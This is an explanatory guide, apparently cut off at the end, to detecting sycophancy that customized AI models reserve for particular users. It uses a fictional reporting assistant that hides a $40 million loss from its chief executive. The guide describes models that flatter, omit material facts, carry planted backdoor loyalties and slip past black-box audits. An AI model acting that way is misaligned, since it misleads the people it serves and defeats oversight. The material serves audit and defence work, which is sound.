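# Finding flattery that a customized AI model reserves for particular people

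## What conditional sycophancy is and why ordinary tests miss it

In research on large language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, praise them or leave out bad news when the facts call for correction or disclosure. Tests usually report it as one rate for the whole model. But many organizations now run customized models, which are general models they have changed through further training on their own examples (fine-tuning), standing instructions that precede every conversation (a system prompt), stored notes about each user (memory), or a combination of these. A customized model can be candid with nearly all of its users and still flatter a few, such as the company's executives, perhaps only on certain subjects. This pattern is conditional sycophancy, and the person or group the model flatters is the principal.

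### Which agreement counts

Agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault, so a usable definition of sycophancy must exclude it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as "inappropriate agreement", meaning that the model endorses what users assert, want or believe about themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or push back. The paper's grader, a language model, first labels the user's claim (valid, refuted, contested, unverifiable and so on). It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, with omission one step more agreeable than a neutral reply. Whether a response counts as sycophantic depends on both labels. The grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples.

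*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition with three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-image; the response shifts toward that cue; and the response loses accuracy, caveats or completeness as a result. Unearned praise or a missing correction can qualify, but politeness and warmth alone do not. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer under a neutral prompt, because a model that lacks the facts cannot be suppressing them.

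### The reporting assistant

A fictional freight company has a reporting assistant that answers staff questions from the project ledgers. Last year the chief executive championed the purchase of a smaller rival, and the acquisition has since lost $40 million. When an analyst asks how the acquisition is going, the assistant gives the revenue, the number of depots merged and the $40 million loss. When the chief executive asks the same question, everything the assistant says is true, but it gives only the revenue and the number of depots merged. The chief executive still gets candid answers about fuel costs and late deliveries, so the omission depends on both who is asking and the topic.

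The chief executive has voiced no opinion, so the case doesn't quite fit Li and colleagues' first condition. The assistant is instead responding to an identity cue, which is anything in the input that indicates who is asking, such as a name, job title, or profile field. The analyst's answer serves as the neutral check because it shows that the assistant can find the loss. An executive might reasonably get a shorter summary than an analyst, but even a short summary of how an acquisition is going should include a $40 million loss.

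### A formal statement, and what an average hides

The terms trigger, payload and backdoor come from computer security. A trigger is the condition in the input that switches a behaviour on, and the payload is that behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a backdoor as a rule with two branches. The system follows one distribution of outputs when a yes-or-no test T equals 1, and a benign one when T equals 0. T can depend on the user's message, retrieved documents, memory and the settings of the surrounding software.

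For conditional sycophancy, let S(u,t) be a rate. Among questions on topic t where the facts call for correction or disclosure, it is the share that the model answers with unwarranted agreement or omission when user u asks. Let S₀ be the same rate for the base model, the model as it was before customization. Then the customized model is conditionally sycophantic if there is a small set K of user-and-topic pairs such that

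- S(u,t) is close to S₀ for every pair outside K, and
- S(u,t) is well above S₀ for the pairs inside K.

The activation rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the behaviour appears, which here is simply S(u,t) inside K.

The customized model has to be compared with its base model, because some sycophancy is normal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without giving them any user information and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. A base model may also treat users of different ranks differently, though the evidence is mixed. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports deference to socially recognized authority, whereas *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) finds that the effect comes from the user's stated opinion rather than their claimed expertise.

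Suppose the freight company has 400 users and ten topics, which makes 4,000 pairs, and suppose the rates are these:

| Who asks | About the acquisition | About the other nine topics |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 70% | 5% |
| The other 399 users | 5% | 5% |

If w is the share of test questions that fall inside K, and S₁ is the rate there, the average over all questions is S₀ + w(S₁ − S₀). When K is one pair in 4,000, the average is 5.016 percent. If K covers five executives and two topics, the average is still only 5.16 percent. In a test of 2,000 questions drawn at random from the pairs, chance alone would shift the average by about half a percentage point, and there is a 61 percent chance that no question has the chief executive asking about the acquisition.

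The 70 percent is a realistic figure for a planted behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, at three sizes to urge users toward extreme actions favouring one politician, but only when the user had shown extreme views that would help that politician. At every size, the behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of the held-out conversations that met this condition. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user lacked such views and at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. On ordinary chats, the trained models' next-word probabilities barely differed from the base model's, with a divergence below 0.006 nats (zero means identical). The training penalized that divergence directly, so a company's careless fine-tune might well produce a larger one.

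w is often zero because standard test prompts carry no identity cue. The tests also tend to be run on a different system from the one people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96 percent of which tested models mainly through an API, the programming interface for developers. The consumer product often adds instructions and memory that the API lacks. When Klem and Peters put the same interpersonal conflicts to four models both ways, the pooled sycophancy rate was higher in the consumer product for three of them (81.6 against 63.6 percent for ChatGPT, for example) and lower for DeepSeek (60.5 against 68.3 percent). API results therefore can't replace tests of the deployed system, and testers can't correct for the gap by assuming its direction.

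### How it differs from a textbook backdoor

In the textbook case, an attacker trains the model to misbehave when it sees a rare string of characters, then later types that string in. Conditional sycophancy doesn't need anyone to enter a special string. The trigger is just the chief executive's profile combined with an ordinary question about the acquisition, and both are present every time the chief executive asks. Matsuoka lists organizational context, permission sets and the accumulated state of a conversation among possible triggers, none of which a filter for odd-looking text would catch. An auditor can guess such triggers far more easily than a random string by using an organization chart, but they can also set off the behaviour every working day without anyone having planned it.

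The payload is also harder to recognize, because flattery comes in degrees, whereas a backdoor has either written malicious code or it hasn't. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) uses eight questionnaire items to measure flattery across three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When three annotators applied Li and colleagues' rule to 48 examples, their agreement on the final label was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is decent, but too low to support a verdict on a single answer. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that flattery can also work by selective omission, without a single false statement. The chief executive's answer would pass a fact-check, and its fault shows only when it is compared with the analyst's.

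Almost nobody is in a position to make that comparison. Du and colleagues note that human flattery often has an audience, as in a meeting or a classroom, while AI flattery usually happens in private. An auditor using an auditor's account gets the candid version. The one person who sees the flattering version has little reason to complain, if the results of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) carry over to executives. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of an assistant. The version instructed to put accuracy first held up best under pushback on a benchmark of factual questions, with 81.9 percent correct compared with 59.6 percent for the unmodified model. Participants nonetheless rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

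The principal is also the person harmed. Lamerton and Roger's planted behaviour serves its politician, whereas the reporting assistant's omission leaves the chief executive to plan the next acquisition without knowing what the last one cost. The evidence on how much harm flattery does in general is mixed. Naveed and Fain detected no difference between the versions in the quality of people's finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions. But they also review earlier experiments that did find harm, in which people grew surer of their own side in personal disputes and failed to correct misconceptions in a technical task. An omitted loss seems closer to the technical task, because the reader lacks a fact and has no hint that it is missing.

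### Three origins

Someone may train the behaviour in deliberately. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 synthetic conversations, and the behaviour stayed narrow largely because of counterexamples in which the model refused because the user lacked the extreme views or the politician was the wrong one. When they trained the middle-sized model without counterexamples, it misfired in 22 percent of conversations where the condition was absent and in 19 percent of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the target. An accidental version, for which nobody writes counterexamples, may therefore also flatter people who resemble the principal, such as the finance chief. That would make it easier to find, but it may not happen.

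The second route is fine-tuning data or ratings that reflect deference to superiors. Du and colleagues describe a long line of research on "upward ingratiation", the agreeable manner subordinates adopt toward people with power over them. A company's archive of executive briefings presumably contains plenty of it, and a model fine-tuned on that archive could learn to use that manner with senior readers. The available evidence concerns sycophancy toward users in general, and the effects are modest. Across three public datasets of human ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer the more agreeable response, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often in cases where agreement was right. The choice of raters mattered a lot. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another.

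Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model against automated judges with written scoring rubrics. They picked 20 values likely to favour sycophancy and, for each, compared a rubric that emphasized the value with one that emphasized its opposite. The rubric for supportiveness, for example, rewarded responses that "validate their views". After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88 percent with the rubrics that emphasized the values and 36.93 percent with the opposite rubrics. OpenAI likewise pointed to user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, when it explained why a 2025 update to GPT-4o had turned sycophantic. It added that its offline evaluations had generally looked good. If a company gives executives' ratings more weight than other people's, training could make the model sycophantic toward executives in particular, but this is an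 inference.

Instructions or memory added at deployment can produce the pattern without any training. A system prompt might ask for upbeat updates to the leadership team, or a memory entry might record that the chief executive dislikes hearing about the loss. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question written for that user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often this happens in companies. Still, they are the clearest evidence that a paragraph of text can make a model with the same weights respond differently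 to different people.

Deliberate training and skewed fine-tuning data both change the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so an auditor who has the weights can in principle find their effects there. A system prompt or memory entry does not change the weights. If the flattery comes from one of these, the model will pass every test run on it alone, and only the deployed system, with its prompt, memory and user profiles in place, will show the fault. The causes can also be mixed. For example, a fine-tuned model may respond to a job-title field that only the live system supplies, so a test without that field will not trigger the behaviour even though it is in the weights.

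### What the auditor can reach

Auditors usually sort access by how far it extends into the model. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also read the weights or the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. Terms for other kinds of access vary between papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for partial access to internals, such as output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to the deployment records: system prompts, logs and the document stores the system retrieves from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Because conditional sycophancy can originate outside the weights,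 it helps to list the kinds of access by what they expose.

| Access | What the auditor holds | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers | The behaviour from any origin, if the auditor can test the live system with the principal's identity cues |
| Deployment records | System prompt, memory, retrieval stores, logs | Instructions or notes that favour a person, and the answers the principal actually received |
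| White-box | Weights and activations | Changes that fine-tuning left behind; a prompt or memory effect only if the auditor loads that text too |
| Training records | Fine-tuning examples, ratings, rubrics | Deference in the material before the model learned from it |

A company that builds on another firm's model typically has the deployment records but not the weights, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe as the most common position in practice. Outside auditors often have only black-box access. How much the missing access matters depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access did in estimating a gap between two groups' average outcomes, but access was decisive in catching a developer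 who had swapped in the answer to a different input. Measuring a company-wide sycophancy rate resembles the first task, and detecting a departure confined to one person looks more like the second, although these two experiments used small classifiers, not language models.

Detection also depends on what the auditor already knows. Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the principal and the activating condition. Their black-box methods, including an automated auditing agent, could not reliably expose the planted loyalty without the principal's name and did only modestly better with it. The freight company's auditor can at least start with a staff directory, which lists people the model might favor.

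## Listing the people, topics and cues that could set it off

Each entry in the auditor's list of candidate triggers should record an identity, a topic on which the model could hold something back, and a channel for telling the model who is asking. A staff directory supplies only the names. If the list leaves out the acquisition, no later test will find the freight company's problem, however many prompts the auditor runs.

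### Who could be singled out

The flattery may depend on a person's name, role or membership of a group. If the trigger is the chief executive's name, a successor will get candid answers. If it is the title, the successor will be flattered too. If it is membership of the leadership team, the finance chief is already being flattered. The auditor should list the name alone and the title alone as separate identities.

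At the freight company, this might reduce 400 users to 40 identities: 18 named people, 12 job titles and ten groups, such as board members or everyone with access to the merger files. The named people should include some who resemble the likely principal, such as a deputy or a predecessor, because the behaviour may spill over to them. In the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples, the loyalty appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about the most affected alternative politician and in none of 11 about the least affected.

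The list should include the intended readers of the model's output as well as the people who request it. For example, if an executive assistant asks for "a one-page update for the chief executive", the mention of the chief executive could set off flattery in a model fine-tuned on executive briefings.

### Which topics

A topic is useful only if there is something unwelcome to report about it. A question about a profitable depot can't distinguish a candid model from a flattering one, because both will give the same cheerful answer. For each topic, the auditor should write down the fact that a candid answer must contain, such as the $40 million loss.

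The obvious topics to test are projects the principal championed, forecasts they made, and decisions they took against staff advice. A few topics where the news is bad but the principal has no personal stake, such as late deliveries, serve as controls. Splitting the company's ten reporting areas more finely might give 25 topics. The acquisition, for example, could become four: the price paid, the losses since, the depots merged and the staff who left.

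Sycophancy also varies by topic for reasons unrelated to the principal. Klem and Peters cite earlier work that found differences between philosophical and mathematical questions, between Arabic and English, and between "I believe" and "they believe". A softer answer about strategy than about fuel costs is therefore weak evidence of flattery reserved for the principal. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the answers two people get when they ask about the same topic in the same words.

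### How the model learns who is asking

| Channel | Example at the freight company | What a test has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A line naming the user, which the software adds at login | The live prompt, including that line |
| Profile or memory | A stored note that the user led the acquisition | The notes the system actually holds |
| The message itself | A signature, or "as I told the board" | The same question with that text changed |
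| Writing style | Four-word questions with no greeting | Real messages, or close imitations |
| Document metadata | The author field or distribution list of an attached report | Attachments with their original properties |
| Voice | A question the chief executive dictates in the car | Audio, with the speaker's permission |

Researchers have studied stored text most closely. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT could at the time learn a user's name from a message, from the memory feature, which could save it from a chat, or from custom instructions, a free-text profile that the software adds to every conversation. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reprints a ChatGPT notification about a memory that the user had not explicitly asked it to save, so a principal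 may have an identifying note on file without knowing it.

Such notes can change answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students to test how five models gave personal advice with and without that material. Adding a memory profile of the user raised overly agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with the profile but a 25 percent rise with the raw conversations, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with the plain chat history and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase arose when the systems extracted notes from conversations, so an auditor should load the stored notes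 rather than the chats behind them.

The chief executive may get softer answers than the analyst simply because the executive's memory file is longer, which could mislead the auditor. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, even synthetic conversations unrelated to the user made Llama 4 Scout 15 percent more agreeable. The analyst therefore needs a memory file of similar length.

Testing one channel may not substitute for testing another, because a trigger that came from a company's own fine-tuning might depend on the format of the training examples, such as a "To:" line at the top of a briefing. The auditor should try that format first. Eloundou and colleagues did find that gender stereotypes in answers were almost perfectly correlated (0.97) between names given through memory and names given through custom instructions, but those stereotypes presumably came from the model's general training.

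Writing style is harder to test, because a model can respond to an identity the user never stated. Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to infer participants' political views from their conversations. Participants judged the inferences at least somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models' political explanations leaned further toward the user's views only when the inference had succeeded. Inferring someone's politics from weeks of chat is very different from recognizing one person from a single question, but a model wouldn't need to recognize the chief executive personally if a curt manner and a mention of the board were enough to set off the flattery.

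Metadata can reach the model without the user typing anything. Matsuoka lists text from emails, documents and tool outputs as a possible trigger, so the freight company's auditor should test with real attachments.

Some assistants process speech directly, which gives them information that a transcript lacks. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to put the same words to three such models in six English accents, with male- and female-sounding voices. Eastern European accents drew less helpful answers, although the tone stayed polite. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) shows that a speaker's identity can act as a trigger without appearing in the transcript. Typed prompts can miss such a trigger, so if executives talk to the assistant, the audit has to include audio.

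### Counting the combinations

Forty identities and 25 topics make 1,000 cells. Trying each of the six channels separately raises the total to 6,000. The channels can also work together, as when a job title matters only alongside a memory note. Six channels have 63 possible combinations, including each channel alone, so covering them all takes 63,000 cells.

How much of this grid the auditor needs depends on whether the trigger is single or joint. A single trigger needs only the person or only the topic, while a joint trigger needs both. With the same rates as before, 5 percent normally and 70 percent when triggered, the averages would be:

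| Trigger | Cells affected | Chief executive's average over 25 topics | Acquisition losses: average over 40 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive, on any topic | 25 | 70% | 6.6% |
| Acquisition losses, for anyone | 40 | 7.6% | 70% |
| Both together | 1 | 7.6% | 6.6% |

An auditor who asks each person a mixture of questions will quickly find a trigger that depends on the person alone. If the trigger depends on both the person and the topic, the chief executive's average rises only from 5 to 7.6 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise. To find this kind of trigger, the auditor has to pair each person with each topic and look at the result for each pair.

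A trigger may have more than two parts. Lamerton and Roger's planted loyalty required a particular politician and a suitable user, and their instructions to some auditing agents broke the second part down further. The user had to show extreme tendencies and want to take real action that would help the politician, and the scenario had to look real, not like a researcher's probe. At the freight company, an extra condition might be that the quarter is about to close or that the question already sounds hopeful. If that condition had ten values, the 1,000 cells would become 10,000.

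Lamerton and Roger suggest a budget of, for example, 20 automated audit conversations per cell, and they consider a brute-force search impractical for even a moderately broad set of candidates. At that rate, 1,000 cells would take 20,000 conversations, which a large company could probably afford, but the 63,000 cells would take 1.26 million. They advise auditors to rank the candidates by plausibility instead, and the company's own records are the cheapest basis for a ranking.

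### What the records can show before any test

The auditor should start with the system prompt and the memory files, because they are short, and search them for every name, title and group on the list and for any instruction about tone, length or audience. The search should also cover the places where Matsuoka says a conditional instruction can be hidden, including retrieval stores, startup files, tool descriptions and plugins. A suspicious line may look harmless. For example, a model told to "keep leadership updates short and forward-looking" would leave out losses first, even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

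The fine-tuning data is usually too large to read, so an auditor might have a language model screen it. Lamerton and Roger tried this on their own training data. They mixed the planted examples into ordinary chats at three concentrations and drew 100 transcripts at random from each mix. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each transcript was as training data, without telling it what to look for. Precision here is the share of top-rated transcripts that were planted.

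| Planted share of the mix | Planted examples expected in 100 | Rated 5 out of 5 | Planted among those | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Two ordinary chats received the top rating in every mix, so precision fell as the planted examples became rarer. The counts are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the same effect would occur in any screening of this kind. The top rating also caught only about a third to a half of the planted examples expected in each sample. Lamerton and Roger argue that this is enough, since a single flagged example would justify an investigation. That is reasonable for text that encourages political violence, because none of it should be in training data.

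Mild flattery should be much harder to spot. An upbeat briefing has many innocent explanations, so one example would not justify an investigation. If a briefing leaves out a loss, the monitor can't detect the omission from that transcript alone. The examples may also be rarer. Suppose 40 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are softened briefings. A random sample of 100 would have a 67 percent chance of containing none of them. If the monitor rated the whole set, with the same 2 percent false alarm rate, it would flag about 200 ordinary examples. Even if it caught 40 percent of the softened briefings, which seems generous, they would make up only about 7 percent of the flagged examples.

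Comparing answers to different addressees on the same topic looks more promising than rating transcripts one at a time, although Lamerton and Roger did not test it. The auditor labels each training example with its addressee and topic, then checks whether the answer includes the fact the topic calls for. Suppose the archive holds 50 analyst reports and 30 executive briefings on the acquisition. If 45 of the reports mention the loss but only six of the briefings do, the rates are 90 and 20 percent, and the auditor puts the combination of executives and the acquisition at the top of the list. The documents compared should have similar dates and lengths, since a briefing from before the loss could not have mentioned it.

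A language model can compare the answers, but its prompt should not show who received which one. When Eloundou and colleagues included the group for each answer in their grading model's prompt, the model labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the groups. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and running each comparison in both orders.

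The auditor should then find out who rated the model's answers during training, whether the company gave anyone's ratings extra weight, and whether the rated conversations contained an identity cue. If executives rewarded soft answers but nothing in the conversations identified them as executives, the model had no basis for treating them differently. It would probably have become softer with everyone, which an ordinary sycophancy test could catch.

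By the same reasoning, the auditor can move a channel down the list if it never appeared in the training data, but shouldn't remove it, because models generalize. A model that learned to flatter "the chief executive" may also have learned that person's name from public sources, and may respond to the name alone.

Records can also mislead by omission. Lamerton and Roger cite work suggesting that an attacker can craft training data that escapes monitoring altogether, and an incomplete archive would have a similar effect by accident. If the records point to 100 of the 1,000 cells, the auditor should test those first but also test a random sample of the other 900.

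### Replaying the principal's own questions

The company also has the actual questions its executives asked. An auditor could ask the model each question again with the original identity, with an analyst's identity and with no identity, then compare the answers. This is a reasoned proposal, not an established way to detect flattery of particular people, but its parts have precedents.

Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT users and generated new answers as if the users had other names. They found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race, and fewer than 0.1 percent of answer pairs on random prompts showed a harmful gender stereotype. At least for those 2024 models, changing only the first name had very little effect. So if an answer stops mentioning the loss whenever the name is changed to the chief executive's, it is reasonable to suspect the customization.

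OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes a different use of replay, in which past conversations are run through a new model to estimate how it will behave after release. The company tried this on four GPT-5-series models with roughly 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*. The article notes that a replayed request looks like normal use and gives the model no sign that it is being tested. That would help with a trigger like Lamerton and Roger's, which required the scenario to look real.

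For the freight company, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Collect the first message of each conversation. Eloundou and colleagues stopped there because a different first answer might have led the user to write different follow-ups.
2. Restore the ledgers to their state on the day of the question, so that each version of the model has the same facts available.
3. Remove names and signatures from the message, then supply the identity through one channel at a time. Leave the access rights unchanged, or the analyst's version may omit the loss because it can't open the file.
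4. Add a version that rewrites the question in neutral language.
5. Have a grader that cannot see the identities check each answer for the required fact.

The neutral version is needed because a replayed question keeps its author's style. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names cannot detect differences that come from how people write or what they write about. If the model still answers the chief executive's original wording incompletely when it is sent under the analyst's name, but answers the neutral wording completely, the cue is probably in the wording.

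The auditor will have few questions to work with. A chief executive may have asked about the acquisition a dozen times, and perhaps never about several other topics on the list. The auditor can add to them by replaying analysts' questions under the chief executive's identity.

Privacy is the more serious limit. OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually cannot share real conversations with outside evaluators, and an executive's questions may reveal unannounced deals or planned firings. Anonymizing the conversations helps only partly. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used a language model to replace direct and indirect identifiers in health conversations while keeping the phrasing and tone. The same method would protect other people the chief executive mentions, but it could hardly disguise the chief executive, because only one person in the company asks such questions.

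With the principal's written consent, the company could run the replay inside its own systems and give the auditor only the counts, plus any answer pairs the principal agrees to release. Eloundou and colleagues similarly had a language model compute totals over private chats and took their published examples from public collections. If the principal refuses, the auditor can write questions from board agendas, but this loses the real wording. Asking for consent also reveals the audit, and someone who had requested the upbeat tone could have the instruction removed, so the auditor should save copies of the system prompt and the memory files before asking.

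## Testing the same question under different identities

Once the auditor has a ranked list of people and topics, the basic test is to ask the model the same question while posing as two different people and compare the answers. These matched prompts are identical except for the identity cue.

### Writing the items

Each test item has a question, the records the model needs to answer it, and a key, which is the required fact already listed for that topic. For the acquisition, the question might be "How is the acquisition going?", the records might be the project ledgers, and the key might be the $40 million loss. The auditor should not change the key after seeing the answers, because it is easy to decide then that an omission was reasonable.

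Some items should call for a judgement instead of a fact. The auditor could attach an anonymous two-page proposal to buy a second rival and ask the model to score it from 1 to 10. The proposal assumes that the first purchase broke even, but the ledgers show otherwise, so a high score is suspicious no matter who asks.

A model changes its answer more easily when it is unsure, which can look like deference. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see how steady their answers were, then suggested a new wrong option in a follow-up turn. On economics questions, a model switched to the suggestion 10.1 percent of the time on average if its answer had never varied, and 37.6 percent of the time if it had.

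The freight company's auditor can start the same way, by asking each question 20 times with no identity attached, and then separate the questions on which the model reliably reports the loss from the rest. The first set gives cleaner evidence, but the second is still worth testing because some flattery may appear only where the model is unsure. When Guo and colleagues attributed the wrong suggestion to a panel of senior economists, GPT-5.4 was no more likely to switch its answer on questions it was sure of. The attribution only changed how its switching increased as it became less certain.

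### Changing only the identity

The auditor now makes two copies of each item, one for the chief executive and one for the analyst. The question, the ledgers, the date, the access rights, the length of the memory file and the position of the cue stay the same. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end, without changing its wording, raised sycophancy in all five models, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

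The cue should identify only who is asking. "I'm the chief executive and I pushed for this deal" contains a rank and an opinion, and the opinion alone could produce the whole effect. *When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions. When a user only claimed to believe a wrong answer, the models agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average. Varying the user's claimed expertise from beginner to advanced changed that rate by no more than 4.4 percent in any model. If the live system stores a note that the chief executive led the acquisition, the auditor should keep it, since it may be part of the trigger. The analyst's version should then include an equally long note about another project.

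The cue also has to be believable. If the auditor types "I am the chief executive" into an account whose profile says "external auditor", the model receives two conflicting identities, and a candid answer is weak evidence that it would be candid with the real chief executive. The auditor can avoid this problem by using a copy of the live system that lets them set the login and profile fields.

Models usually give a different answer each time, so the auditor should collect several answers for each copy, using the live system's settings. The number needed depends on the size of the effect, which the next section covers. Each answer needs a new conversation with memory switched off, or the model may store a note during one run and use it in the next. The auditor should also alternate between the two identities, in case someone updates the software halfway through.

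### What to score

For the acquisition, the auditor could record three outcomes:

| Outcome | How to score it | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the loss there? | Yes or no | "It has lost $40 million." | Revenue and depots only |
| Does it get its proper weight? | 2 for a main finding, 1 for a passing mention, 0 if absent | The loss comes first, with its cause | "Some early costs aside, integration is on track." |
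| What score does the second proposal get? | The model's own number, 1 to 10 | 4, citing the false assumption | 8, praising the ambition |

The second outcome is needed because a model can mention the loss but give it too little prominence. The third detects flattery that keeps every fact but changes the verdict.

Li and colleagues propose accepting differences in tone, length or detail as long as the answer leaves out nothing material. Under this rule, an 80-word answer to the chief executive that opens with the loss is fine, even if the analyst gets 300 words and a table.

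Differences in length complicate the comparison because a shorter answer has to leave something out. One remedy is to set the same word limit in both versions. Another is to check which facts the shorter answer keeps. Suppose the answer to the analyst contains three pieces of good news and three of bad, and the answer to the chief executive contains only the three good ones. A model picking three of the six facts at random would pick all the good ones 1 time in 20. That could happen once, but is very unlikely to happen in answer after answer.

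### A grader that cannot see who asked

The grader, human or language model, needs only the question, the answer key and the answer. The auditor should first remove names, titles and greetings from the answer. The wording may still reveal who the answer was for, so the auditor should also ask a second grader to guess which answers went to the chief executive. If it guesses right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. One fix is to have another model reduce each answer to a list of factual claims, then grade the list. This can show whether accuracy is lost, but it removes the evidence of how much weight each answer gave each claim.

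Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a partly blinded grader, which was given the conversation but not the name of the experimental condition. They list errors that depend on context as a remaining risk. In all 24 of its errors on the 299 human-labelled examples, the grader flagged a response that most of the annotators considered acceptable. It missed none of the 131 responses they had flagged. It matched 93 percent of the labels on which the annotators were unanimous and 79 percent of those on which they split. On 99 further examples that were not in its instructions, it agreed with expert judgments 92.9 percent of the time.

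These errors do limited damage if they affect both users equally. The grader wrongly flagged 24 of the 168 acceptable responses, or 14.3 percent. At that error rate, the freight company would measure omission rates of 74 and 19 percent when the true rates were 70 and 5 percent. The gap would shrink from 65 percentage points to 56, which is still easy to see.

Grader errors are much worse when they affect one user more than the other. Suppose the model omits the loss 5 percent of the time for both users but writes more warmly to the chief executive. If the grader wrongly flags 14 percent of acceptable warm answers and 4 percent of acceptable plain ones, it will report omission rates of about 18 percent for the chief executive and 9 percent for the other user, and the gap will be due entirely to tone. A grader that rewards politeness will instead miss omissions in courteous answers. If it misses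 half of them, it will report a true rate of 70 percent as 35 percent.

People are prone to this too. Across the studies by Rehani and colleagues, participants who read chatbot conversations tended to associate sycophancy with empathy, and they viewed one of its facets, excitement, favourably. A grader asked which of two answers is "better" could therefore easily prefer the flattering one. Narrow questions seem safer. When Rehani and colleagues had three language models rate chatbots on eight specific items, the ratings separated chatbots told to flatter from those told to challenge the user. Those chatbots were designed to differ sharply, so softened business reports would be a harder test.

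A second grading model is only a limited check, because both models may make the same mistakes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had two models judge responses written under several personas, each with its own style of sycophancy. The judges' sycophancy scores had a correlation of 0.95, yet each judge identified the persona behind a response only about 58 percent of the time. The auditor still needs human labels for a sample of the company's own answers, including warm answers that state the loss and cold ones that omit it.

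### Ordinary models also respond to identity

Suppose the customized model omits the loss in 12 percent of its answers to the chief executive and 5 percent of its answers to the analyst. This gap alone is weak evidence that customization caused the difference, because the model may have treated the two users differently beforehand.

The profile experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives some idea of how large such differences can be. Its test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 probes. Each probe is a single message, written by a language model in the voice of one of 953 synthetic people, and exploits something about that person, such as a credential in an unrelated field. The changes below are percentage-point differences from the results for the probe alone, averaged over the 14 models.

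| Material before the probe | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matched profile (the probe's supposed author), no conversation history | +6.97 |
| Mismatched profile (a very different person), no conversation history | +0.35, not statistically distinguishable from zero |
| Long maths and science conversation, no profile | −1.45 |
| Matched profile, then the same maths and science conversation | +2.42 |
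| Author's own past conversations, no profile | +1.70 |
| Matched profile, then the author's past conversations | +3.53 |

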